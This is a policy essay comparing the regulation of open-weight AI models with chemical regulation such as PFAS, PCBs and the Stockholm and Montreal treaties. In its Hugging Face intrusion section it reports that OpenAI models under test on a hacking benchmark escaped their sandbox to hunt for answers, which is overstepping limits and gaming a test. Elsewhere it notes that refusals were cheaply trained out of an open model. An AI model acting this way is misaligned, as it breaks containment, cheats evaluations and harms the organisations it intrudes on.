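DDT also has an acceptable purpose, which is controlling insects that carry disease. Countries may use it this way, in line with World Health Organization guidance, if they have no safe, effective and affordable local alternative. The parties review the need at least every three years, and they kept the exemption in their reviews through 2023. Global use fell by only about 30% between the early 2000s and 2012–2014.

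South Africa's experience explains some of this caution. In 1996 it began replacing DDT with pyrethroids, a less persistent group of insecticides, but a mosquito species resistant to them returned. Reported malaria cases more than doubled by 2000, to over 60,000. The country brought back DDT that year, and cases fell to under 16,000 by 2002. New drugs also contributed to the fall, but a DDT ban with no exemption would have left the health service without an insecticide it turned out to need.

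### Replacing one bad chemical with another

PFOA, which manufacturers used to make non-stick coatings, has a chain of eight carbon atoms. In 2006 eight companies agreed with the EPA to phase it out by 2015. DuPont replaced it with GenX, a related chemical that has a shorter chain and leaves the body within days instead of years. But GenX hardly breaks down in the environment, and in 2017 residents of Wilmington, North Carolina, learned that it was in their drinking water.

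The EPA had reviewed GenX as a new chemical in 2009 and ordered the company to capture or destroy 99% of the releases from manufacturing it. But the plant upstream of Wilmington was also discharging GenX as a by-product of another process, which the order did not cover. In 2021 the agency set the safe daily dose of GenX at 3 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, compared with the 20 it had set for PFOA in 2016. It has since cut the PFOA figure far below 3, so GenX is probably the less toxic of the two, but it was a poor substitute as far as water supplies were concerned.

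A substitute can avoid the harm its predecessor caused but cause a different one. HFCs, which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and inhalers, don't deplete the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, the parties to the Montreal Protocol had to amend it to phase down HFCs.

One remedy is to regulate related chemicals together, so that a company can't get round a listing by adding one more carbon atom. Générations Futures' *Les PFCA à chaîne longue (C9 à C21) classés polluants organiques persistants* (2026) reports that the EU has added PFOA's longer-chain relatives, those with 9 to 21 carbon atoms, to its list of POPs as a group.

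The EU's proposed universal PFAS restriction goes much further and would cover around 14,000 chemicals, according to CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*. It defines PFAS by structure, so a chemist can tell from a molecule's formula whether it is one. Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden submitted the proposal in January 2023. Their preferred version would ban PFAS 18 months after the law took effect, with derogations (exemptions) of a further 5 or 12 years for uses that still lacked good alternatives. Active ingredients in medicines and pesticides would be exempt without a time limit because they have their own laws.

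The scientific evaluation is complete. The committee that assesses costs and benefits adopted its final opinion on November 19, 2026, more than five years after the formal process began, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that the committee supports new legislation, expected in early 2027. No universal ban was in force in December 2026 because the European Commission still had to write the restriction and member states had to vote on it.

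María Ottati, who chairs that committee, defended derogations in the spring for cases where an immediate ban would do more harm than good (AIHA, 2026). The risk committee wants conditions attached, including a management plan for each site, consumer labels and emissions reports. These conditions will need inspectors, but the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) found that a third of member states carry out no checks on existing PFAS restrictions.

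A class rule also requires many decisions about exemptions. According to slides from ECHA (2026), the committees did not evaluate in detail eight sectors that the five countries had added after the public consultation, including military uses, machinery and some medical applications. Regulating a class saves regulators from having to prove that each chemical is dangerous, but they take on much of that work again when each industry requests an exemption.

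### What an exemption could mean for weights

The parties to the Montreal Protocol could allow an inhaler company 100 tonnes of CFCs without allowing a hairspray maker any. Once the company used up its supply, it had to ask again. But a developer who publishes model weights for hospitals to use also gives them to everyone else, and the copies don't get used up. An exemption for a restricted model would therefore have to take the form of hosted access, a secure copy for a vetted user, or a delay before general release.

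Hosted access is the easiest form of access to end. A provider can switch off some safeguards for an approved user, record what the user does and withdraw permission later. The drawbacks are less privacy for the user and dependence on the provider.

A secure copy gives the user more independence. The simplest version relies on the user's promise not to share the file, which is weak protection. Meta released its first LLaMA model in February 2023 only to approved researchers, and somebody posted the weights publicly about a week later. A stronger version keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of a chip, and the model needs a key from the developer each time it starts. If the developer stops issuing keys, the exemption expires much as a CFC quota does. Researchers have broken such protections when they had physical access to the machine, so vetting users would still matter.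 Requiring keys also gives the developer some of the control that the user wanted to escape.

Permission to hold a model may not be enough to make it usable. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish between making a model available and giving people the means to use it. They estimated in early 2025 that the graphics chips for running Llama 3.1 405B locally would cost at least $200,000, even with the model compressed. A small hospital with permission to hold such a model might still need a grant or a shared facility to run it.

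Delay is the only one of the three that ends in publication, and its length has varied widely. Commey compared the time from announcement to the release of the weights for five models. OpenAI took 264 days with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing a small version in February, two larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Moonshot AI took eleven days with Kimi K3 in July 2026. Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss came out on the day their developers announced them.

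Commey chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't establish a trend, and the measure can also mislead. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing. Counting from the announcement gives a delay of zero, even though the company had held the model back. A regulator would learn more by counting from the end of training.

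The GPT-2 delay gave researchers time to study how convincing the model's text was and how well software could detect it. When the delay ended, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. But in August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI released the full-size model, two recent graduates published their own copy of it. The problem of rival releases arose here too, even though hardly anyone was building such models at the time.

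### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best test so far of whether these alternatives could replace open weights. A malicious dataset first ran code on one of the company's machines. The attacking agent then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal clusters. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to July 9–13 and explains that OpenAI had been testing models on a hacking benchmark when they escaped their restricted environment to look for the answers in Hugging Face's data.

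According to Forlini, Anthropic's hosted models Opus and Fable refused to help analyse the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Using its own copy of GLM-5.2, Hugging Face finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days, and the attack data, including stolen credentials, never left its systems.

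This need would clearly pass the first part of the Montreal test, but it is less clear whether it would pass the second, because Hugging Face might have had other options. In February, OpenAI had launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that relaxes restrictions for verified defenders, but it added Hugging Face only after the incident. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley of the security company Noma Security said that no leading provider offered responders a verified way round the refusals. Her claim seems too strong given OpenAI's programme, though such a programme is little help to a company that has not joined before an attack.

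A vetted private copy would probably have been enough for Hugging Face, which had the hardware and the expertise. It advises other defenders to have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident", which does not require the weights to be public. Commey likewise suggests that operators of critical infrastructure keep a vetted model that need not be published, or that providers offer an emergency mode limited to a particular case and reviewed afterwards. The emergency mode would have prevented the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send the stolen credentials to an outside company.

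The attacker was already inside Hugging Face's network with working credentials, and could have stolen a private copy of a restricted model stored there during the incident the copy was meant to help with. To prevent this, a responder would have to keep the copy disconnected from its ordinary systems until it was needed.

The other difficulty is that nobody knows in advance who will be attacked. Hugging Face, a well-known AI company, would pass almost any vetting, but a rural hospital might never apply. Giving everyone a copy would soon defeat the purpose because, as with restricted downloads for researchers, the risk grows with the number of copies. If each holder has an independent 0.25% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 92% with 1,000 organisations but only about 5% with 20 regional response centres. Those centres could hold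 the copies and help whoever was under attack, much as a public laboratory tests samples for hospitals that lack the equipment. They would be slower than a team with its own model, and many simultaneous attacks could overwhelm them.

A review can also keep defenders from using a new model when they need it. If Z.AI had submitted GLM-5.2 for a 60-day review on its release date in June, the review would still have been under way when the attack began on July 9. Hugging Face would have had to use an older open model, and nobody has measured whether one would have worked as well. An earlier submission or a rule allowing vetted responders to use secure copies during a review would have reduced this problem.

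The incident is good evidence for giving defenders a model they control, but much weaker evidence for giving one to everybody. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Open publication does, however, serve defenders whom officials did not think to include, an advantage no exemption scheme can match.

### Regulating models as a class

If a regulator blocks one model and leaves a near-equivalent alone, users will switch to it, as manufacturers switched from PFOA to GenX, and the replacement may be worse. Petropoulos and colleagues note that within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Blocking gpt-oss might therefore have moved users from a model with a published worst-case test to models without one. The judges in the asbestos case similarly faulted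 the EPA for neglecting substitutes.

A regulator could define a class as an original model and everything people make from it. That would include the hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with their refusals removed, but also harmless derivatives, such as a translation tool. It would miss an equally capable model that another company trained from scratch. A derivative's origin can also be hard to prove if somebody renames it and trains it further, whereas a chemist can identify a PFAS from its structure.

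A class defined by capability fits the danger better. It would include every model that scores above a set level on a common test after a serious attempt to modify it, no matter who trained it. Biology and hacking would need separate classes, just as they need separate comparisons.

Class regulation is also less useful for models once one member of the class is public, because another model with the same abilities gives an attacker little more. Restricting an additional PFAS still helps, since different PFAS can add to the same person's exposure. David Sacks made a version of this argument about models after the Hugging Face incident, objecting to limits on American models for tasks that Chinese models already do (SiliconANGLE (2026)). The argument is sound for models with equivalent abilities, but it doesn't justify publishing a more capable one.

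A class rule for weights would therefore be most useful before the first release. When several developers approach the same dangerous capability, the regulator could apply the same tests and pause to all their models, which would lower the chance that one developer publishes its weights while the others wait. If a comparable model became public anyway, the regulator could lift the pause on the rest, unless they were more capable or added a new kind of risk.

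Derivative models are so numerous that they would need a lighter procedure. REACH offers a useful method called read-across, in which a company uses test results from one substance to predict the properties of a similar one. Under a similar rule for models, someone who spent $10,000 adapting gpt-oss to write legal summaries could publish the result without a new review, because the change would be well within what OpenAI's worst-case test covered. A biology company that trained gpt-oss heavily on unpublished laboratory data would have to test the result before releasing it, because that training might go beyond what OpenAI tested.

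## Handling models that are already public

A release rule applies to future models, and by the time it takes effect, people will have downloaded many models it would have covered. Chemical regulators have faced a similar problem for half a century with chemicals that were already in use when restrictions began, and PCBs are the best-documented case.

### Half a century of getting rid of PCBs

Factories in at least ten countries made about 1.3 million tonnes of PCBs between 1930 and 1993, mostly for transformers and other electrical equipment. Melymuk, Blumenthal and colleagues estimate in *Persistent Problem* (2022) that dilution and careless handling turned this into about 17 million tonnes of contaminated oil, equipment and waste.

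Governments acted fairly quickly once they knew PCBs were in the environment. The Swedish chemist Sören Jensen reported the contamination in 1966, and by 1972 Sweden had banned the manufacture, import and use of PCBs, according to *Revisiting old lessons from classic literature on persistent global pollutants*. The United States banned manufacture in 1979 under the Toxic Substances Control Act, but owners could keep using sealed transformers they already had.

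The Stockholm Convention set goals for countries to take remaining PCB equipment out of use by 2025 and to manage the waste safely by 2028, usually by burning it at high temperature. *Environmentally sound management of remaining PCBs* (Harte, 2025) explains that the treaty requires only "determined efforts" to meet these goals. In April 2025, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that both seemed out of reach, with only 30% of countries on track.

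By 2016 countries had eliminated about 17% of PCB-contaminated material, at about 200,000 tonnes a year. At that pace the rest would take about 70 years. National reports to the treaty's secretariat show even less progress. Harte (2024), in *Towards the 2025 and 2028 targets on PCB elimination*, gives totals of about 333,000 tonnes destroyed at home and 260,000 exported for disposal. *Reviewing the relevance of dioxin and PCB sources for food* estimates that treating the remaining 14 million tonnes would cost $14 billion to $70 billion, at $1,000 to $5,000 a tonne. The main international fund had less than $1 billion for all persistent organic pollutants.

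Ontario and Czechia cut their stocks of pure PCBs by about 99% in a decade, while the US stock has fallen by only about 3% since 2006. The United States never ratified the convention and still has poor records of where its PCBs are. EHN's *Most of the world agreed on safe PCB waste disposal* credits compliance monitoring and record-keeping for the Canadian and Czech reductions. Wealth matters too, since 20 of the 23 countries that already manage their PCBs safely have high incomes.

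PCB levels in air, water and short-lived animals fell quickly after the controls of the 1970s, then more slowly. Concentrations in human milk have fallen steadily. However, *Environmental chemistry and ecotoxicology* cites research showing that polar bears in East Greenland carried as much PCB in 2013 as in 1983. The model in *Import, use, and emissions of PCBs in Switzerland from 1930 to 2100* estimates that Swiss landfills hold about 300 tonnes of PCBs today and will still hold 200 tonnes in 2100.

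Even this slow clean-up has no close equivalent for model weights, because one surviving copy can be used to replace all the others. The record-keeping applies much better to models. A government that wants companies to stop using a particular model has to know which products contain it, and hardly anyone currently has that information.

### Who pays under Superfund and the PFAS settlements

Congress passed the Superfund law in 1980 to clean up abandoned waste sites. It makes four groups liable: the current owner or operator of a site, whoever owned or operated it when the dumping happened, companies that arranged for disposal there, and transporters who chose the site. They are liable even if they weren't negligent, and even for dumping before 1980. If the harm can't be divided, the government can usually recover the whole cost from any one of them. General Electric stopped discharging PCBs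 into the Hudson River in 1977, before the law existed, and has since spent about $1.7 billion on dredging.

Congress taxed oil and chemical companies to pay for cleaning up sites whose polluters had vanished. It let the taxes lapse in 1995, which left the general public paying more of the cost, and revived them in 2021 and 2022. In 2024 the EPA added PFOA and PFOS to the substances that the Superfund law covers.

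Water suppliers sued the makers of PFAS without waiting for Superfund. In 2023, 3M agreed to pay $10.3 billion to $12.5 billion over more than a decade, and DuPont and two related companies agreed to pay $1.185 billion, without admitting liability. The money goes mainly towards testing and filtering drinking water. New Jersey's 2025 settlement with the DuPont companies includes a $475 million reserve so that the public doesn't have to pay if the companies go bankrupt.

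Superfund would be hard to copy for weights, partly because a file has no site and no current owner. In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court also narrowed who counts as arranging for disposal. Shell had sold pesticides to a distributor and knew that some spilled during deliveries. The court held that Shell was not liable because it had meant to sell a useful product, not to dispose of waste. A developer who publishes a useful model, knowing that a few people will misuse it, could make the same defence.

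The PFAS settlements pay for filters at waterworks because nobody can remove PFAS from a whole river basin. They suggest a more practical approach to public weights, in which a regulator would spend most of its money on protecting the likely victims.

### What each measure can still reach

The table lists the main options for a model that is already public. The judgements about reach are inferences.

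| Measure | Whom it affects most | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from hosting platforms | People who find models on the main websites | Existing copies, file-sharing and re-uploads under new names |
| Duties on cloud providers | Users who must rent hardware to run large models | Small models, private machines and foreign clouds |
| Procurement bans | Government agencies and their suppliers | Everyone else, including attackers |
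| Registration of risky derivatives | Companies that publish adapted models openly | Anonymous and private derivatives |
| Incident reporting | Victims, investigators and companies with logs | Attacks that nobody connects with a model |
| Stronger defences | Attackers using any model, open or closed | Organisations that don't install them, and some biological threats |

In August 2024, the company Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model. Programs that fetched the model from that address stopped working. Other people soon put up a mirror on the same website, and users switched to it by changing one line of code. No law prohibited this. A legal ban would have required Hugging Face to take down the mirror too and look for renamed copies.

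Websites often identify a file by its hash, a short code computed from the contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a list of forbidden files would miss altered copies of a model. Cloud providers normally don't inspect what customers store or run. They could check customers' identities and look for unusual use of large groups of chips, but a hospital running a banned model would look much like one running a permitted model. The duty would be most useful for models as large as Llama 3.1 405B, which few people can run on their own hardware.

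The main argument for such measures, made by MacCarthy, is that a US ban can reach Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Ordinary businesses would then avoid a banned model as they avoid other illegal goods. Governments ban guns and child sexual abuse images even though some people still get hold of them. MacCarthy also quotes a reply from the reporter Tony Peng that published weights spread worldwide within minutes, so a US ban would stop legitimate American users while attackers abroad downloaded the model.

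Both can be right, since they are talking about different users. In the equation for copies, removal lowers the copying rate c but leaves existing copies in place. It would deter many of Commey's opportunistic attackers, a few of the sophisticated ones, and nearly all of the defenders, who obey the law. Whether removal is worthwhile depends on where the harm comes from. If a flawed model is ranking job applicants unfairly, or people casually use an image model to make fake nude pictures, most of the harm comes from ordinary use and removal prevents much of it. If the danger is one capable group building a pathogen, removal does little to prevent it, and a hospital might lose the model it relies on to investigate break-ins.

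MacCarthy's comparison with guns also leaves out that a ban makes guns scarce and expensive on the black market, whereas a single seller of a banned model could supply everyone who asked.

### The EU's power to order a recall

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make any commitments it offers binding. A provider that refuses a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion.

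The EU AI Act takes the terms "withdrawal" and "recall" from ordinary product law. It defines withdrawal as preventing an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as returning the system to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. A provider cannot recall downloaded weights in any of these ways.

If ordered to, the provider could still delete its own download pages, shut down its hosted version, ask platforms to remove copies and warn the companies it knows are using the model. It could also revoke the licence, which might persuade companies such as banks to stop using the model, even if criminals ignored it. But Article 93 applies to providers, so orders against hosting websites and people with copies would have to be made under other laws. The Commission would have more influence over the next version because the provider has not yet published it.

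The Act also gives providers that put a model on the EU market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply with its duties. This includes the provider of DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025. By that deadline, people will have had copies of the model for more than two and a half years.

### Chinese models in American companies

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models in American business. The investigation began in April, focusing on where the models came from and how companies acquired them. According to the press release (Select Committee on the CCP, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026), the investigation also considered whether American companies had to choose between expensive US models and cheap Chinese ones.

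Chinese models have spread widely. They made up 41% of downloads on the leading website over the previous year, according to the House report described in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) puts their share of AI workloads worldwide at 1% in late 2024 and 30% a year later.

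The committees looked closely at three companies. In the part of the report that Bot Mutiny reviewed, they did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen for an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day, and runs them on servers in the United States. DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a model from Moonshot AI, and the public found out only when an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model.

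The committee chairmen compare this with Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that the two companies' equipment threatened American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later ordered carriers to remove it and provided $1.9 billion, which covered about 40% of the approved costs. It added about $3 billion in December 2024.

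The precedent supports acting early, but replacing a model should usually be easier than replacing a radio tower. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to a different model almost immediately. Finding the models is harder because, as the chairmen point out, people can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

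Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme, a standard for recording where models come from, and an AI bill of materials, which lists the models inside a product. They would also bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who expects companies to keep choosing the cheaper model and ignoring security.

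Congress was already considering two measures to restrict procurement, neither of which was law in October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes a House bill that would stop federal agencies from buying software built on restricted models, and a clause in the Senate's defence bill that would extend a Pentagon ban to derivatives. These are models fine-tuned, compressed or merged from a restricted model, or trained on its outputs.

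A ban of this kind protects the government from hidden flaws and from dependence on a foreign supplier, but it has almost no effect on misuse. The House report describes how, in late September and early October, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Removing Qwen from Airbnb's help desk would not have made those banks safer. A test based on a model's country of origin also allows an equally dangerous American model.

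### Duties on people who adapt and host models

A bill of materials shows which models a company uses but doesn't make anyone responsible for changes to them. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* divides responsibility among the original developers, the people who adapt models, the hosting services and the companies that build applications. It came out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, a website for sharing code. To reduce fake nude images, for example, developers can screen the training data, people adapting models can add filters, hosts can refuse models made to produce them, and application companies can let victims report pictures. The scheme was voluntary and preliminary, and the paper acknowledges that some responsibilities can end up belonging to none of the groups.

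Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. The person's legal duties as a provider are limited to the modification.

This threshold is far too high to catch the most worrying changes. According to the House report, testers cut the refusal rate of Z.AI's newest open model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. At $2 an hour for a chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, $4,400 pays for about 3 × 10²¹ operations, or 1/4,000 of the threshold for Llama.

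Registration would work better if it depended on how someone changed the model. A rule could require developers to register a derivative before publishing it if they trained it to remove refusals or trained it on specialist data about pathogens or hacking. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* counts more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face, most of which would not have to be registered. People who make derivatives for crime would not register them, but hosts could then refuse any unregistered model advertised as lacking safeguards.

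Incident reporting has a different gap, because the publisher of an open model may not know that an incident has occurred. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and the EU AI Act has a similar duty for systemic-risk models. A company that hosts its model can find misuse in its logs, but the publisher of an open model may first learn of an attack from the news. Reports about open models would therefore have to come from victims and the firms that investigate break-ins. Their reports could identify the model if traces of it remained, and give other likely targets time to protect themselves.

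Strengthening those targets is the only measure in the table that works regardless of who has a copy of the weights. It means paying for faster security updates at hospitals and small utilities, and for screening DNA orders. This work has to continue, as a waterworks has to keep replacing its filters, because later techniques can make the old weights more capable.

### Liability, insurance and bonds

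Somebody has to pay for those defences and compensate people who are harmed anyway. Making developers liable for these costs would also give them a reason to be careful before release. The main obstacle is proving which model caused the harm, and PFAS victims have had similar difficulty proving the source of theirs.

Kevin Hardwick, a firefighter with several PFAS in his blood, sued ten manufacturers on behalf of nearly everyone in the United States. In 2023 the Sixth Circuit threw out the case because he couldn't show which companies had made the chemicals in his body. People living near DuPont's West Virginia plant did better because they could point to a single source and an earlier settlement had paid for a panel of scientists to study PFOA. The panel used health data from about 69,000 people and found probable links between PFOA and six diseases. DuPont had agreed not to dispute that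 PFOA could cause any disease the panel linked to it. In 2017 DuPont and its spin-off Chemours settled about 3,550 claims for $671 million.

A cyberattack rarely leaves such clear evidence. The attacker may have used several models on a private machine and wiped it afterwards. Even if investigators identify the model, as they seem to have done in South Korea, the developer can argue in court that the attacker would otherwise have used another one. This is the marginal-risk argument again, and it gets stronger with each comparable release. When plaintiffs could not identify the manufacturer of a product, some courts have divided damages by market share, as California's Supreme Court did for the drug DES in 1980. That was reasonable because every company's DES was much the same, but a model's share of downloads is a poor measure of how much it helped an attacker.

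A developer may also be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Requiring it to secure money in advance, through insurance or a bond, helps much less when few victims can prove their case. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion in harm, for an expected harm of $50 million. If the developer could pay only $500 million, its expected liability is $5 million. If victims could prove that the release caused their harm in just one case out of five, its expected liability falls to $1 million. Requiring the developer to secure $2 billion would raise this to $4 million, still less than a tenth of the expected harm. With the same $2 billion secured, expected liability would reach $16 million if better evidence let victims prove four cases out of five.

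US law requires some other industries to provide financial security before any harm occurs. Coal companies must post a bond before they start surface mining, and they get it back once they have restored the land. Nuclear operators carry $500 million of private insurance for each site and contribute to a shared pool after a major accident, which brings the total coverage to about $16 billion. Investigators can nearly always tell which mine or reactor caused the damage, but harm from model weights may be harder to trace. A bond for weights would also lack a natural end, since the developer can't restore anything to earn its money back. Returning the bond after a fixed period, such as ten years, would be arbitrary, and insurers would have little basis for setting premiums without a history of claims. A university group might be unable to afford a bond or insurance.

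From December 9, 2026, a new EU product liability directive will make it easier for some claimants to prove their case. It treats software as a product and lets courts presume a causal link that is likely but too hard to prove because of technical complexity. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so a company that publishes weights to attract cloud customers is probably more exposed to liability than a university.

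The Superfund taxes are a better precedent than a bond for harm that nobody can trace to a particular model. A levy on large developers, open and closed, could pay victims and fund defences without a court having to decide which model an attacker used. It would charge careful and careless developers alike unless the rate depended on how a model performed in pre-release tests.

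## Bringing other countries into the rule

A levy on developers, like a review before release, binds only the companies that a government can reach. The EU had this difficulty with PFOA. The Council of the European Union concluded in *Council Decision (EU) 2015/633* (2015) that wider international action was necessary because the chemical can travel too far for European measures alone to be enough.

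Still, a country benefits from cutting its own pollution even if others don't cut theirs. In the mass balance, a stock settles at E/k, so if countries responsible for 80% of emissions stop emitting, the stock eventually falls by 80%. In 1988 the EPA estimated that controlling CFCs would bring the United States benefits of about $1.4 trillion if it acted alone and $3.6 trillion if other countries joined, at a cost of $21 billion either way.

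With weights, a single publication anywhere supplies everybody. Suppose that n developers are outside the rule, and that each has an independent probability x of publishing an equivalent model while the others wait. The chance that at least one does so is:

q = 1 − (1 − x)ⁿ

In the two-period example, waiting was the better choice only if q was below one sixth. With one outside developer, x can be as high as 17%. With five, x has to be below about 3.6% for each of them. If defenders use the delay to halve the harm, q can be as high as two fifths, which allows about 10% for each of the five. Real developers watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but the calculation shows how much more a treaty on weights would have to achieve than a chemical treaty, which can be useful even while some producers stay outside it.

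### How the Stockholm Convention adds a chemical

More than 180 countries belong to the Stockholm Convention. InforMEA, a portal for environmental treaties, reproduces the text, and Article 8 sets out how the parties add a chemical:

1. A party proposes the chemical and supplies the information that Annex D requires. The secretariat checks that nothing is missing.
2. A review committee of government-appointed experts screens the proposal against the Annex D criteria.
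3. The committee writes a risk profile and decides whether the chemical is likely to travel far enough and do enough harm to warrant global action. A lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to stop.
4. The committee prepares a risk management evaluation, which covers possible controls, their costs and the alternatives, and then makes a recommendation.
5. The Conference of the Parties decides whether to list the chemical for elimination or restriction, and with which exemptions.

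If the committee rejects a country's proposal, the country can resubmit it and eventually appeal to the conference. Both bodies try to reach consensus. If they fail, the committee can decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting, and the conference by a three-quarters majority.

A listing normally takes effect one year after the treaty's depositary notifies the parties. According to Japan's Ministry of the Environment, a party can stay out by rejecting the listing within that year, or by declaring when it joins the treaty that no new listing will bind it until it formally accepts. Acceptance can take years. According to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to Annexes A and C of the Stockholm Convention* (2022), a listing that the conference adopted in 2011 came into force for Canada in August 2022. The 2009 listing of PFOS, a PFAS once common in stain repellents and firefighting foam,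 did not bind China until 2014.

The histories of three PFAS show how long the main procedure takes. UNEP's *Perfluorooctane sulfonate proposal* (2005) summarises Sweden's case for listing PFOS. UNEP's *Recommendation by the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee to list perfluorooctanoic acid* (2018) follows PFOA's progress through the committee's review, and the OECD does the same for PFHxS, which some manufacturers had used to replace PFOS. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendments to the Annexes of the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2024) gives the dates the listings took effect.

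| Step | PFOS | PFOA | PFHxS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Sweden, 2005 | EU, June 2015 | Norway, May 2017 |
| Screening | 2005 | 2015 | October 2017 |
| Risk profile | 2006 | September 2016 | 2018 |
| Management evaluation | 2007 | 2017, with an addendum in 2018 | 2019 |
| Decision to list | 2009 | 2019 | June 2022 |
| In force for most parties | August 2010 | December 2020 | November 2023 |
| Total time | About 5 years | 5½ years | 6½ years |

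The pandemic caused part of the delay for PFHxS by forcing the parties to postpone most of their 2021 conference to the following year. But the procedure is slow even when nothing goes wrong. The committee meets about once a year, and Beveridge & Diamond's *Perfluorinated Compound Nominated for Listing in Stockholm POPs Convention* projected at least a year between the later stages. The conference normally meets every two years, and the parties then have a year to opt out. Even an uncontested proposal with perfect timing would take about four and a half years.

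AISI estimated that open-weight models trail the frontier on cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months. At that rate, open-weight developers could catch up with successive frontiers nine to sixteen times in the 66 months that PFOA took. A treaty that listed dangerous models individually would list models that people had already downloaded and, in many cases, stopped using.

The slow procedure does produce agreement. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 January 2022* (2022) reports that the parties had listed 18 chemicals on the committee's recommendation and refused none. Faster voluntary action has left larger gaps. The eight companies that agreed in 2006 to phase out PFOA almost eliminated it from their emissions and products, but UNEP notes that manufacturers in China, India and Russia did not take part. A pact among American AI companies to hold back dangerous weights would likewise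 not cover developers in other countries.

### The duty to stop new pollutants

Article 3 of the Stockholm Convention, a less well-known provision, is closer to what a release rule needs. It requires a country that already assesses new pesticides or industrial chemicals to regulate with the aim of preventing the production and use of new ones that have the characteristics of persistent organic pollutants. National officials apply the Annex D criteria before production begins, without a conference vote on each chemical.

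Under an AI agreement that followed this pattern, each government would promise to review its own developers' weights before publication, using common tests and thresholds, and to stop any release that failed. The agreement would contain no list of models, so it could work as fast as the national reviews.

An agreement on model weights would need to fix the weaknesses of Article 3, though. The duty applies only to countries that have an assessment scheme, so a country can avoid it by not setting one up. The wording "with the aim of preventing" leaves room for half-hearted effort. Countries also don't have to tell each other which new chemicals they assessed or why they allowed them. The treaty required the parties to agree on a procedure for dealing with non-compliance "as soon as practicable", but they did so only in 2023, 22 years after adopting the treaty. An agreement on weights would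 have to make a review scheme compulsory for any country with capable developers, and require governments to exchange their results before a release. That exchange would itself be sensitive, because a report on how a model helps to make a pathogen would be useful to anyone trying to make one.

The United States signed the Stockholm Convention in 2001 but has never ratified it. President George W. Bush sent it to the Senate the next year, but Congress could not agree on how American law should respond when the parties listed more chemicals. Some members wanted the EPA to act on new listings fairly automatically, while others wanted it to make its own case under domestic law. They could not agree even though the treaty would have let the United States accept each new listing separately. American officials still attend as observers, without a vote.

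The trade rules put little pressure on a country that stays out. A party may export a listed chemical to a non-party if the chemical still has a permitted use and the buyer certifies each year how it will use the chemical and that it will minimise releases. Many American companies have stopped using the listed chemicals anyway, under domestic rules or commercial pressure. But a treaty on model weights without the United States would leave out the country with the most advanced developers, and senators would probably ask the same question about who gets to change the thresholds.

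### How the Montreal Protocol brought countries in

The Montreal Protocol gave countries much stronger reasons to join. Article 4 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), as amended, required parties to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and exporting CFCs to them in 1993. Parties also had to ban imports from non-parties of listed products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A factory owner therefore couldn't escape the treaty by moving to a country outside it and selling back to members. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992, the year before the product bans took effect.

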